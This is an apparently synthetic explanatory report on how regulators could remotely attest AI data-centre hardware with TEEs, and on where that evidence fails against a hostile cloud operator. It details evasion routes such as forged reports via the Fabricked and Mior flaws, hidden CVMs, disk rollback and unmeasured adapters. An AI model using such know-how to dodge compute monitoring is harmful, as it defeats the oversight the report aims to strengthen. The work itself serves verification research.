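# Remote attestation of AI hardware with trusted execution environments, and how it compares with physical attestation when the cloud operator is the adversary

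## What a remote verifier needs to know about an AI machine

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant verifier signed evidence of its identity and of the software it loaded. Server processors from Intel and AMD can do this, and so can AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor or GPU whose code and data the hardware isolates from the host machine's software and administrators. Vendors built the current generation for cloud customers who do not want the cloud operator to read their data. People who work on AI governance have since taken an interest, because the same evidence might let an outsider check what an AI data centre is doing without visiting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what such an outsider might want to learn,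 such as how much computation a training run used, where the chips are and how they connect to each other. TEEs on AI chips still need research and development before a regulator could rely on them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Suppose a company tells a regulator that a particular rack of GPUs in someone else's data centre runs one approved model and nothing else. The regulator has never seen the rack and can only exchange messages with it over a network. Every message passes through equipment that the data centre's owner controls. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) works through a larger version of this situation, in which a firm declares that its 10,000 GPUs only run inference for a fixed set of models, meaning that they answer requests with finished models and train no new ones.

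### The parties

Remote attestation here involves four parties. The chip vendor designs the GPUs and the processors beside them, and puts a secret key into each chip. The cloud operator owns the rack and runs both the building and the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. The tenant rents the rack and supplies the model. The verifier, here the regulator, wants to know whether the tenant's statement is true.

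The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the device the "attester" and the vendor that vouches for it the "endorser". It also separates the "verifier", who appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", who acts on the result. The regulator does both jobs, so "verifier" covers both here.

In ordinary cloud use, the tenant is also the verifier, and the TEE protects it against the operator. In the rack case, the tenant is making the claim and may have the same reasons as the operator to make a false one. Gloria Z points out that in a dispute over a treaty, the parties may be a single entity or may collude. The vendor is not always a separate company either. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the main standards for security chips,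 notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Customers then lose some of the assurance they had when a plot required two companies.

### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives that string. A regulator who holds the hash of an approved model can therefore check a claim about hundreds of gigabytes of weights by comparing a few dozen bytes. A measurement is a hash, recorded by the hardware, of the code or configuration it loads.

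A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner signs with the secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not who that holder is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, such as a chip. Certificates form a chain in which the vendor's root key signs an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs the chip's key, and the chip's key signs the evidence. The verifier only has to hold the vendor's root public key in advance. Gloria Z remarks that without the chain, we would know only that some key had signed the hash.

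A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends and the chip includes in what it signs. If the right number comes back, the chip signed after the verifier chose it. Birkholz and colleagues caution that this dates only the signing, and the hardware may have collected the signed values much earlier. For example, a chip can sign a firmware measurement taken at boot three weeks ago together with today's nonce.

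The TEE keeps the operator out of the computation. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how this works. The processor reads data from main memory, decrypts them with a key used only for that workload, computes on them inside the isolated region, and encrypts them again before they leave. The hypervisor still manages the memory but handles only ciphertext. Intel's older design, SGX, protected a single process and was poorly suited to AI because it struggled with memory-hungry work and did not support GPUs. Newer designs, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

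The machine sends out a signed report called a quote. In outline, the chip combines measurements with a nonce and signs them, and the signature can be traced back to the vendor.

### Physical attestation

In this report, physical attestation means evidence about one particular device, where someone the verifier trusts has physically checked the device's identity, integrity and custody. For example, a regulator could instead send an engineer to read the serial numbers, open the chassis, look for parts that should not be there and seal it again. Someone the engineer trusts would then watch the room.

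"Physical attestation" needs a definition here because the literature has no settled one. Roth and McMillin (2013), in *Physical Attestation of Cyber Processes in the Smart Grid*, use the phrase for checking what a computer in an electricity grid reports about its own behaviour against physical measurements. Their later *Physical Attestation in the Smart Grid for Distributed State Verification* uses the grid itself as a channel that is hard to falsify, since a real change in one place has effects that others can observe. Neither method involves opening a computer's chassis.

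The definition used here draws more on a distinction in Birkholz and colleagues. A verifier usually trusts a device indirectly, because the manufacturer vouches for every device it makes. The verifier can also choose to trust only one specific device by storing its key, after a security analysis of that device or a check with whoever vouches for it. Birkholz and colleagues narrow trust this way because someone with physical access to a device can attack it in ways that a distant party cannot, so a machine on one's own premises may deserve trust that an identical machine elsewhere does not.

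Physical and remote attestation can be combined. After a GPU has been inspected, it can go on signing quotes for years, and the regulator can check them remotely. The regulator then relies on an examination of that particular chip and a record of where it has been since, rather than on the vendor's assurances about a whole product line. The effort needed to check integrity varies widely. A modest inspection might only confirm that the seals on a chassis are intact. But even opening the machine is not enough if the verifier does not trust the hardware's designer. In that case, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the verifier has to check that the manufactured chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor.

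### Seven claims inside one

"This rack is as claimed" packs at least seven statements together, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the next.

A remote verifier first needs to know that the device is genuine, meaning that the vendor made it and certified the key it signs with. Evidence in the right format doesn't prove this, because an emulator can produce it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes testing a tool on Arm's version of a trusted execution environment, with an emulator supplying the signing key and chip identifier because no production hardware was available. That was legitimate for an experiment, but a dishonest operator could run an emulator too. The vendor's certificate chain is supposed to let the verifier distinguish an emulator from a genuine device.

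Next, the machine has to be running the stated code. The verifier compares the measurement in the quote with a reference value it already holds. For the rack, "code" has to include the model's weights, the program that serves them and the settings that change how it behaves. Gloria Z cites Trail of Bits' security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which focused on settings of this kind that the measurement might miss. A match only identifies the software, so someone still has to review the approved software to determine whether it does what the regulator wants.

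The evidence must also be fresh, because an operator could otherwise present a quote saved last month, when the rack was compliant. A nonce addresses this, subject to the timing limit already described.

A verifier may also need to know that a machine is the same one it checked before. For example, a regulator that approved a rack in January may want to confirm in June that the same chips are responding. A vendor's certificate alone can't confirm this, because any healthy chip of the same make would pass. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Signing keys are a poor way to identify a chip over time, because on the major TEEs they change with each security update. Sakurai instead relies on an identifier unique to each processor, which Intel, AMD and Arm all expose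 under different names.

Custody is a separate claim from sameness, though the two are easy to confuse. For the regulator, "in the stated custody" means that the rack is in the named operator's facility, under whatever guard the operator promised. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach observe in *Mind the Gap* that a quote certifies a processor model, a firmware revision and a launch state, but gives no evidence of the processor's location. They describe an operator who removes an approved machine from its facility. The machine keeps its valid identity, so it can keep producing acceptable evidence from an uncontrolled place until somebody updates the inventory.

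The sixth claim is that the rack's stored state has not been rewound. Suppose the approved software keeps an encrypted log of every job on disk, as Gloria Z suggests it might. The operator cannot read or edit the log, but it may still be able to copy the disk on Monday, let the rack run until Friday, and then restore Monday's copy. The rack would still run the stated code, but four days of the log would be gone. A fresh quote does not rule this out, because it can describe an old state. O'Gara and colleagues list monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the components that governance hardware may need.

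Finally, the verifier needs to know that the machine is running "nothing else". A quote describes only one CVM, and Gloria Z notes that the same hypervisor could start a second one with a different model in it. Because the two are isolated from each other, the first cannot report the second. If 1% of her 10,000 GPUs are left undeclared and each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, together they perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Over a hundred days, or about 8.6 million seconds, they would perform close to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

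This last claim is harder to establish for a rack than for a single server, because a rack contains many devices. Birkholz and colleagues discuss a comparable case, a large network router with many slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, but only a main slot communicates with the verifier, and it must also describe the layout of the whole router. The regulator needs the same kind of description from the rack, since valid quotes from eight GPUs do not rule out a ninth.

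### Three adversaries

How hard it is to establish any of these claims depends on what the operator can and will do. Three levels of adversary are enough for the argument, and each includes the powers of the one before.

A software-level operator controls the host software, firmware, network and power but does not tamper with the hardware. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from the American research organisation, describes an adversary with much the same reach, who fully controls the hypervisor, host operating system, network and disks, and can stop and start virtual machines at will. MITRE assumes that the hardware is sound and the signing keys are safe, and leaves physical attacks to the cloud provider's own security. Customers must therefore trust the provider's physical security, though they need not trust its hypervisor. That is acceptable to a bank worried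 about a rogue administrator. The regulator has more reason to object, because the same company controls both.

A physical-level operator can also open the machine and attach equipment to it. ANSSI gives a malicious cloud provider as its example of a physical attacker, and notes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. The attacker in Sakurai owns a machine, fits a device between a memory module and its slot to extract secrets, and passes the machine off as a reputable organisation's.

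A vendor-level adversary can also use the chip maker's signing keys, or force the chip maker to use them, without physical access to the machine. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a chip's key can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement. ANSSI includes both manufacturers and those who can coerce suppliers in this class. Worrying about such an adversary would be excessive for most commercial audits but is reasonable between rival states, and O'Gara and colleagues want governance hardware to withstand attackers potentially up to that level.

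Seven claims against three adversaries make twenty-one separate questions. The table gives one way in which each claim could be false of the rack.

| Claim | False if, for example |
|---|---|
| The device is genuine | an emulator with a stolen key signs the quote |
| The code is the stated code | the rack loaded a retrained copy of the approved model |
| The evidence is fresh | the operator presents last month's quote |
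| It is the same device as before | another genuine rack answers in its place |
| It stands in the stated custody | the rack now sits in an unguarded warehouse |
| Its stored state has not been rewound | the operator has restored an old copy of the disk |
| Nothing else runs on it | a second CVM trains a different model |

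## How a processor and a GPU sign evidence about themselves

In each server in the regulator's rack, the processor signs a quote about the CVM, and every GPU signs a report about its own firmware. The regulator needs the quote to identify the model and the GPU's report to identify the GPU that runs it. The regulator also needs a reason to believe that both describe the same machine.

### An Intel TDX quote, step by step

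The operator's hypervisor builds the CVM, even though the design assumes that the hypervisor is hostile. It adds memory pages one at a time by calling the TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The module hashes the pages as the hypervisor adds them. A dishonest hypervisor can still add the wrong page, but then the hash will not match the expected value.

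This first hash is MRTD, the measurement of the trust domain (Intel's name for a CVM). According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a technical review of the design, the module hashes the page's address in the CVM's memory and then its contents in blocks of 256 bytes, each with its own address. The same firmware at a different address therefore gives a different MRTD. After the last initial page, the hypervisor closes the measurement so that nothing can extend it.

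The initial pages contain the CVM's virtual firmware, which is the first program it runs. The operating system and the model come later, and for them TDX has four runtime measurement registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3]. Each starts at zero. Software in the CVM cannot overwrite a register, only extend it with a new value:

RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ value)

The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end, and SHA384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output. The value appended to the register's current contents before hashing is normally the hash of the next piece of code. Suppose, using made-up four-character hashes, that the kernel hashes to 3fa1 and the initial ramdisk, a small file system the kernel uses while starting, hashes to 90de. The register goes from 0000 to SHA384(0000 ‖ 3fa1), say b7c2, and then to SHA384(b7c2 ‖ 90de), say c9d7. An operator who swaps the kernel gets a different final value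 and has no practical way to make the register reach c9d7.

In this procedure, called measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it. The virtual firmware records its configuration in RTMR[0] and records the kernel, its boot settings and the ramdisk in RTMR[1]. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assigns RTMR[2] to applications and lists RTMR[3] as reserved.

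The TDX module computes MRTD, but each of the four RTMRs contains only what software inside the CVM recorded there. The regulator therefore has to start from MRTD, which identifies the firmware. If a reviewer has confirmed that this firmware always records the kernel before starting it, then RTMR[1] identifies the kernel. If that kernel always records the next program, RTMR[2] identifies that program, and so on up to the program that hashes the model's weights. If any program in this chain has not been reviewed, the regulator cannot rely on the measurements of anything loaded after it. For example, a modified kernel could record the hash of the approved model and then load a retrained one.

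To obtain evidence, software in the CVM requests a report from the TDX module and supplies 64 bytes of its own, the report_data field, which the processor copies into the report unchanged. This field holds the verifier's nonce. The CVM can also generate a new key pair and include a hash of the public key, so that the verifier can open an encrypted connection that only this CVM can answer. When several items have to share the 64 bytes, the CVM hashes them together.

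At this point the report has no signature that an outsider could check. The processor protects it with a message authentication code, a checksum made with a secret key that never leaves the processor, so only software on the same machine can verify it. Intel's quoting enclave, a small program that runs in an SGX enclave on the same host, checks the message authentication code and signs the report with its own attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.

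The verifier then needs a reason to accept the attestation key. When the quoting enclave first starts, it generates the key pair and passes the public key to a second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave. That enclave checks that the key comes from a genuine quoting enclave on the same platform, then signs it with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which the processor derives from secrets in its hardware. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK when the operator registers the machine, after checking that its processors and firmware are in good standing. So Intel's root certifies the PCK, the PCK certifies the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the quote. This chain can be trusted only if Intel keeps its keys safe, an assumption that the next section examines.

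### What AMD does differently

In AMD SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, hashes the CVM's initial memory and signs the reports itself, so SEV-SNP needs no quoting enclave (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The Secure Processor boots before the main cores, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
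| Launch hash | MRTD, covering the virtual firmware | launch digest, typically covering firmware, kernel, ramdisk and kernel settings |
| Software loaded later | four RTMRs | no registers |
| Bytes supplied by the CVM | 64 | 64 |
| Signer | quoting enclave | AMD Secure Processor |
| Certificates, from the top | Intel root, PCK, attestation key | AMD root key, key for the processor family, chip's own key |

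AMD's lack of runtime measurement registers is the difference that matters most to the regulator. AMD's launch digest covers more than MRTD does, but it leaves out anything that arrives after boot, such as file systems mounted from disk and code downloaded over the network. Rezabek and colleagues say the lack of runtime measurement is the obstacle to running their protocol on AMD machines.

One way round this is to fix everything in advance. The CVM's owner divides a read-only disk into blocks, builds a hash tree over them, and puts the root hash in the kernel's boot settings, which the launch digest covers. The kernel then checks each block against the tree as it reads it, so a digest computed before the CVM starts can cover hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Any change to the model changes the launch digest, but this matters little for a rack that is supposed to run one approved model.

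The other approach adds the missing registers in software. A TPM is a security chip that records boot measurements and signs them, and a vTPM is its software version for virtual machines. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a vTPM that runs inside the CVM, at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system. The AMD report carries a hash of the vTPM's public key in its 64-byte field, so the regulator can tell that the vTPM belongs to this CVM. The vTPM can then record software as it loads. The regulator also has to review the vTPM's code and check its signature.

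AMD also lets the CVM's owner sign the expected digest before launch, in a structure called an identity block. If the computed digest differs, the Secure Processor refuses to finish the launch, so the CVM never runs. Without an identity block, a modified image runs until somebody examines a report.

### The GPU's report

A processor's TEE does not extend to the GPU. The GPU needs the weights and inputs unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them, so NVIDIA built a second TEE into its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation. NVIDIA has published little about how this TEE works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design on an H100 by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting messages to the closed parts and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

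During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU boots, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a separate attestation key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. The chain up to NVIDIA's root has five certificates.

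A GPU report contains 64 records, which can be thought of as hashes of firmware and configuration. To check them, a verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are lists of correct values signed by NVIDIA. This leaves the regulator in a weaker position than with the CVM, where it can compute the expected hashes without anyone's help if the software is open source and builds identically every time. The GPU firmware is closed, so the regulator relies on NVIDIA for both the chip's identity and the correct values.

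A verifier can run these checks itself, usually with a program inside the CVM. NVIDIA also offers a Remote Attestation Service that compares the GPU's report and the processor's measurements with the manifests. A later section discusses intermediaries like this service.

The GPU's measurements don't identify the model. Gu and colleagues describe them as covering components such as firmware and configuration, and the same firmware can run any set of weights. The regulator has to learn from the CVM which model is running, because the CVM's software loads the weights and sends them to the GPU.

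### What ties the GPU to one CVM

The regulator could receive a valid quote and a valid GPU report from chips in different buildings. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI, the GPU includes a nonce in its report and signs both. But neither the nonce nor the firmware hashes identify a CVM, and software elsewhere could ask another GPU for a report with the same nonce.

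The link starts with an encrypted session. When the GPU driver inside the CVM starts, it performs a handshake with a control processor on the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol. The handshake gives the two sides a shared secret, from which they derive all their other keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these derived keys for an H100. One copy of each key stays inside the CVM and the other inside the GPU.

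The hypervisor still carries the traffic between the CVM and the GPU. The CVM encrypts data in its private memory and copies the ciphertext to a shared staging buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. If the operator swaps in a different GPU partway through, the new GPU cannot decrypt the data because it does not have the keys.

The rest of the link depends on the CVM's software. The processor's quote identifies the driver and the attestation agent, which collects evidence. A reviewer has confirmed that the driver sets up the session and keeps the keys in the CVM's private memory, and that the agent requests a report from the GPU at the other end. The reviewer has also confirmed that the agent includes a hash of that report in report_data, so the processor's signature covers it. The regulator can then trace the evidence remotely from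 Intel's certificate to the CVM's software, and from that software to a particular GPU report.

The processor doesn't check what the 64 bytes mean, so an unreviewed agent could fetch a report from a healthy GPU somewhere else and the processor would still sign the hash.

The handshake must also authenticate the GPU with a key that belongs to the chip that signs the report. Otherwise a hostile host could complete the handshake itself, with an emulated GPU, and pass only the report requests to a real one. SPDM is designed to authenticate devices as well as set up sessions, but much of NVIDIA's implementation is closed, which limits how far an outsider can confirm that it does so correctly.

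Sources disagree about whether the session keys are negotiated before or after attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues write that the keys are negotiated earlier, while the GPU's control processor is starting and before anyone requests a report. If the checks pass, the user can switch the GPU into its "ready" state. The earlier negotiation seems more likely, because Gu and colleagues traced the driver's code, while Asad and Grunseid mention the order in passing in a study of speed. If so, software in the CVM controls whether the GPU is used. A careless tenant could skip the check, which is another reason for the regulator to review the agent.

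Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the protection. Commands to the GPU's control processor travel encrypted, but the pointers that keep track of them sit unencrypted in shared memory. An attacker on the host might change those pointers to repeat, reorder or skip commands. Confidential mode hid nearly all of the GPU's control registers when the researchers scanned them from the host, but 1,042 fields still returned values that have no public explanation. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

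Systems differ in how they package the combined evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes embedding NVIDIA's signed report, together with details of the machine, in the user data field of the TDX quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, far less than a GPU report, so it presumably has to contain a hash. *C8s* (2026), a design for running whole clusters of servers confidentially, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine, and a verification service checks it alongside the processor's measurement. Putting two reports in one file doesn't bind them together, so either one signature has to cover both or the verifier needs some other reason to think they belong together.

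### Several GPUs in one CVM

Large models need several GPUs, and the links between them are another place where an operator could interfere. The first Hopper software allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves the faster NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted to preserve performance. An operator who tapped an NVLink cable or switch could read that traffic and perhaps alter it.

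The Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink. NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs together in this way on its HGX B200 and newer HGX B300 systems. Each GPU has its own fused key, so a regulator should expect eight reports from a server with eight GPUs. The agent has to collect all of them and include them in what the processor signs.

The next change is Trusted I/O (TDX Connect on Intel, SEV-TIO on AMD), which would remove the staging buffers. A trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the GPU and passes its evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly, and the processor's hardware enforces which devices have that access. This would tie the GPU to the CVM more tightly than today, because the processor would take part in admitting the GPU instead of signing whatever hash the agent supplies.

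Most of this was still in preparation in early 2026. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February, and that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid found the same kind of buffers on Blackwell with the later version 595.

### What confidential mode costs

Operators would resist confidential mode if it slowed AI work badly. In its own 2026 tests, NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an HGX B300 server with TDX, with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The serving software included recent changes to make confidential mode faster.

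Asad and Grunseid ran paired tests on eight B200 GPUs. They work at Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, so they are independent of NVIDIA but have a stake in the result. With a well-configured system, they measured a loss of about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard serving software, the loss was 30 to 40%.

They traced much of that gap to how often the processor sends work to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, which sends it through an encrypted command channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, confidential mode made it take only 1.04 times as long. The large slowdowns therefore come largely from software that can be fixed.

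Training had a higher overhead, 10 to 13% on eight GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange data over the encrypted links. This matters more to a regulator than the inference overhead, since a developer would notice it on a training run that lasts for months. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or of starting a CVM. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. A regulator who wants fresh evidence every hour would need it more often, and neither set of tests measured the overhead of repeating it.

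### One verification from nonce to key

This example uses one server from the rack, a TDX machine with a single GPU. The approved weights are encrypted on its disk, and the regulator's key server holds the key. The hashes below are invented and far shorter than real ones.

The regulator sends the nonce 7c1e. The agent in the CVM passes it to the GPU and receives a signed report, which hashes to e05b. The agent then creates a key pair whose public key hashes to 42ab. It hashes the nonce and the two hashes together, gets 93d4, and requests a quote with 93d4 in report_data. It sends the regulator the quote, the GPU report, the public key and a log of everything that software in the CVM has recorded in the RTMRs.

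1. Nonce: the regulator hashes 7c1e, the public key and the GPU report in the same way and also gets 93d4. It finds 7c1e in the GPU report too. Last month's quote would fail here. The match settles nothing until the next two steps succeed, because anybody can write 93d4 in an unsigned file.

2. Signature: the regulator checks the quote against the quoting enclave's public key and the GPU report against the GPU's attestation key. An edited document would fail here.

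3. Chain: the PCK signed the quoting enclave's key, and Intel certified the PCK. The regulator follows this chain to its own stored copy of Intel's root certificate, since a root that arrived with the evidence could be a fake. It does the same for the five NVIDIA certificates.

4. Revocation: Intel publishes lists of keys that it no longer stands behind, and NVIDIA runs an online service that gives the status of each certificate. The regulator consults both. A stolen key that the vendor doesn't know about would still pass.

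5. Measurements: the quote contains MRTD a4f0, RTMR[0] 1b22, RTMR[1] c9d7 and RTMR[2] 58ee. RTMR[2] covers the agent, the program that serves the model, its settings and the encrypted weights file. All four match the regulator's reference values, and the GPU's records match NVIDIA's manifests. If RTMR[1] had been 0d6f instead, the regulator could have replayed the log to find the file responsible. The log needs no signature of its own, because a false one would not reproduce the signed register values.

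6. Policy: the regulator requires a minimum firmware version, debug mode switched off and the GPU in confidential mode. A server with old, vulnerable firmware can pass the first five steps and fail this one. Asad and colleagues make the same point about AMD, where a valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware.

7. Key release: the regulator encrypts the key for the weights with the CVM's public key and sends it. The operator can intercept the message but cannot decrypt it. Nor could the operator have substituted its own public key earlier, because the hash in the first step would then have differed from 93d4. The CVM decrypts the weights, the agent switches the GPU to its ready state, and the model starts.

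Intel's *infrastructure setup* guide lists similar checks for a TDX quote, covering the certificate chain, the version of the trusted components, the measurements and the report data. The conclusion about the GPU takes an extra step, because it relies on the review of the agent behind 58ee. If the hardware and the vendor's keys are sound, the accepted quote by itself supports exactly this sentence:

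After the regulator chose the nonce 7c1e, a processor produced a report on a CVM running on it. The processor's attestation key traces back to Intel's root, and its firmware was no older than the regulator requires. The report shows that the CVM started from firmware a4f0 with debug mode off, and that software in the CVM had since brought its registers to 1b22, c9d7 and 58ee. It also lists 93d4 as the report data the CVM supplied.

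## The assumptions behind an accepted attestation report

The regulator wants to believe more than the accepted quote supports. It wants to believe that the server runs the approved model and that nobody outside the CVM can change or imitate it. To get from the quote to that belief, it needs five premises:

1. The chip vendor certifies only keys that belong to genuine chips, and nobody else has obtained one of those keys.
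2. The processor's hardware and firmware keep the host's software out of the CVM.
3. The measurement covers everything that affects how the CVM behaves.
4. The measured software does what the tenant claims.
5. Nobody has opened the machine and attached equipment to it.

If the keys are sound, the regulator can infer from a valid signature that the chip is real. If isolation also holds and nobody has tampered with the hardware, the regulator can infer from the chip's signature what happened inside the CVM. To infer the machine's behaviour from that, the regulator also needs a complete measurement of well-reviewed software. A quote will often still pass every check in the worked example when one of these premises is false, so the regulator has to judge the premises on other evidence.

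### The vendor's keys

Anyone who can sign with the vendor's root key can make an ordinary program pass for a chip, and verifiers normally assume the vendor will not do this. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) says that manufacturers probably won't attack their own TEEs indiscriminately, but that a verifier cannot ignore the risk completely.

A vendor that issued false certificates in bulk would endanger its whole business, and somebody would probably notice. A single false certificate, issued under pressure from a government, would be far harder to detect. This risk matters most under a treaty when one party has jurisdiction over the chip maker. None of the attacks described below involved a dishonest vendor, so the concern is based on what a vendor could do.

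Keys can also leak from chips that the vendor made honestly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that recovered the seed for a chip's attestation keys. The AMD Secure Processor derives a different key from this seed for each firmware version, so a machine running old firmware normally cannot sign a report claiming a newer version. Anyone who holds the seed can compute the keys for other versions, so the version number in that chip's reports is no longer evidence of an update.

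### Isolation, and how Fabricked broke it

SEV-SNP relies on a table in main memory, the Reverse Map Table, to keep the hypervisor out of a CVM. The table records who may use each 4-kilobyte page, and the hardware checks it on every access to main memory. The Secure Processor has to set the table up correctly when the machine starts. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious operator could spoil this setup without the Secure Processor detecting it. The hypervisor could then read and change the CVM's memory. The researchers also ran a CVM in debug mode and forged attestation reports.

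The attack required control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware (the UEFI), but no physical access or special equipment. A software-level operator has that control. AMD already tells customers not to trust the motherboard's firmware, so the attack fell within AMD's threat model, the set of attackers the design is supposed to resist.

AMD fixed the flaw. The summary of its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the bulletin lists updates for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which span three processor generations. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, which seems low from a verifier's perspective, since forged reports defeat attestation altogether.

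The bulletin also lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each series. On the 9005 series, for example, the SEV-SNP component must be at 0x5 or above. The regulator can add this minimum to the policy step of its checks so that a server without the update fails.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD released the server updates between 26 November and 15 December, and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026. Until late November, there was no fixed version for a regulator to require. A regulator that accepted an AMD attestation report in October 2025 could not have told from the report whether the operator had used the flaw, and the later update does not make that report more reliable.

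The update also closes only one route of attack. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same interconnect, which links processor cores, memory and devices on AMD's chips. Like Fabricked, it leaves memory protections uninitialised while passing the Secure Processor's checks, and it produces valid reports for a CVM of the attacker's choosing. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* treats such flaws as a class, which arises because designers built these interconnects for performance, and security has different requirements. A regulator shouldn't assume that the version it required after Fabricked also stops Mior.

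Researchers published Mior in November 2026 alongside *SKYFALL*, which attacks a different part of the processor and recovers data that a CVM has left in the cache. According to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, while Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor. Skyfall does not forge reports, but it could still matter to the regulator if the leaked data included the private key that the CVM uses to receive the weights.

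No counterpart to the Fabricked attack is known for Intel, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues looked at both vendors at first and gave up on Intel because the mechanism that checks its interconnect is proprietary and undocumented. Intel supplies signed software to configure each platform, which gives motherboard makers less freedom than AMD does. This may help, but outsiders can't easily confirm it.

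Isolation flaws of this kind can often be repaired, and the attestation report can reflect the repair. When a faulty signature check let an administrator load malicious microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor), AMD made the report show whether a machine had the fix. The regulator can therefore replace the assumption that the hardware isolates correctly with a weaker one, that as of today nobody has published an unrepaired flaw affecting the machine's firmware version. The regulator has to check this again every time a new attack appears.

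### What the measurement leaves out

Schlüter and colleagues prepared their attack by installing modified firmware on a motherboard and starting the machine. SEV-SNP switched on as usual. Nothing verifies that firmware, and the launch digest covers only the CVM's own initial memory, so a verifier comparing digests would have found a match.

AMD deliberately left the host's firmware out of the measurement because it reasoned that untrusted firmware cannot affect a CVM that the hardware isolates. The same reasoning applies to the hypervisor, the host's drivers and every other program on the machine. A measurement can safely omit a component only if isolation makes that component harmless, so an isolation flaw also makes the measurement incomplete.

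Other omissions occur inside the CVM, where isolation doesn't help, such as the unmeasured settings that Trail of Bits looked for in its WhatsApp audit. Suppose the program serving the regulator's approved model reads a setting at startup that contains the address of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model responds. The program hashes the main weights file into RTMR[2] but not the setting or the adapter. If the operator changes the address, users get a model that nobody approved, but the quote still passes because every register keeps its approved value.

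A reviewer can look for such gaps by listing everything that enters the CVM after launch, such as settings, downloaded files, remote commands and the clock. The measured code should either record each item or check it against something already measured, such as a fixed value or the public key of a trusted signer. Any remaining items need an argument that they can't do harm. Users' prompts always belong to this last group, because no reference value could exist for them. The argument fails if a prompt can make the serving program load new weights or run commands.

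The registers record code when the CVM loads it, so they stay the same if an attacker later alters the program in memory, and the report doesn't show the change.

### Whether the measured software does what the tenant claims

A matching hash is only as useful as the review of the software behind it. If the reviewers missed a bug that lets a user take control of the serving program, the rack will still attest to the buggy program.

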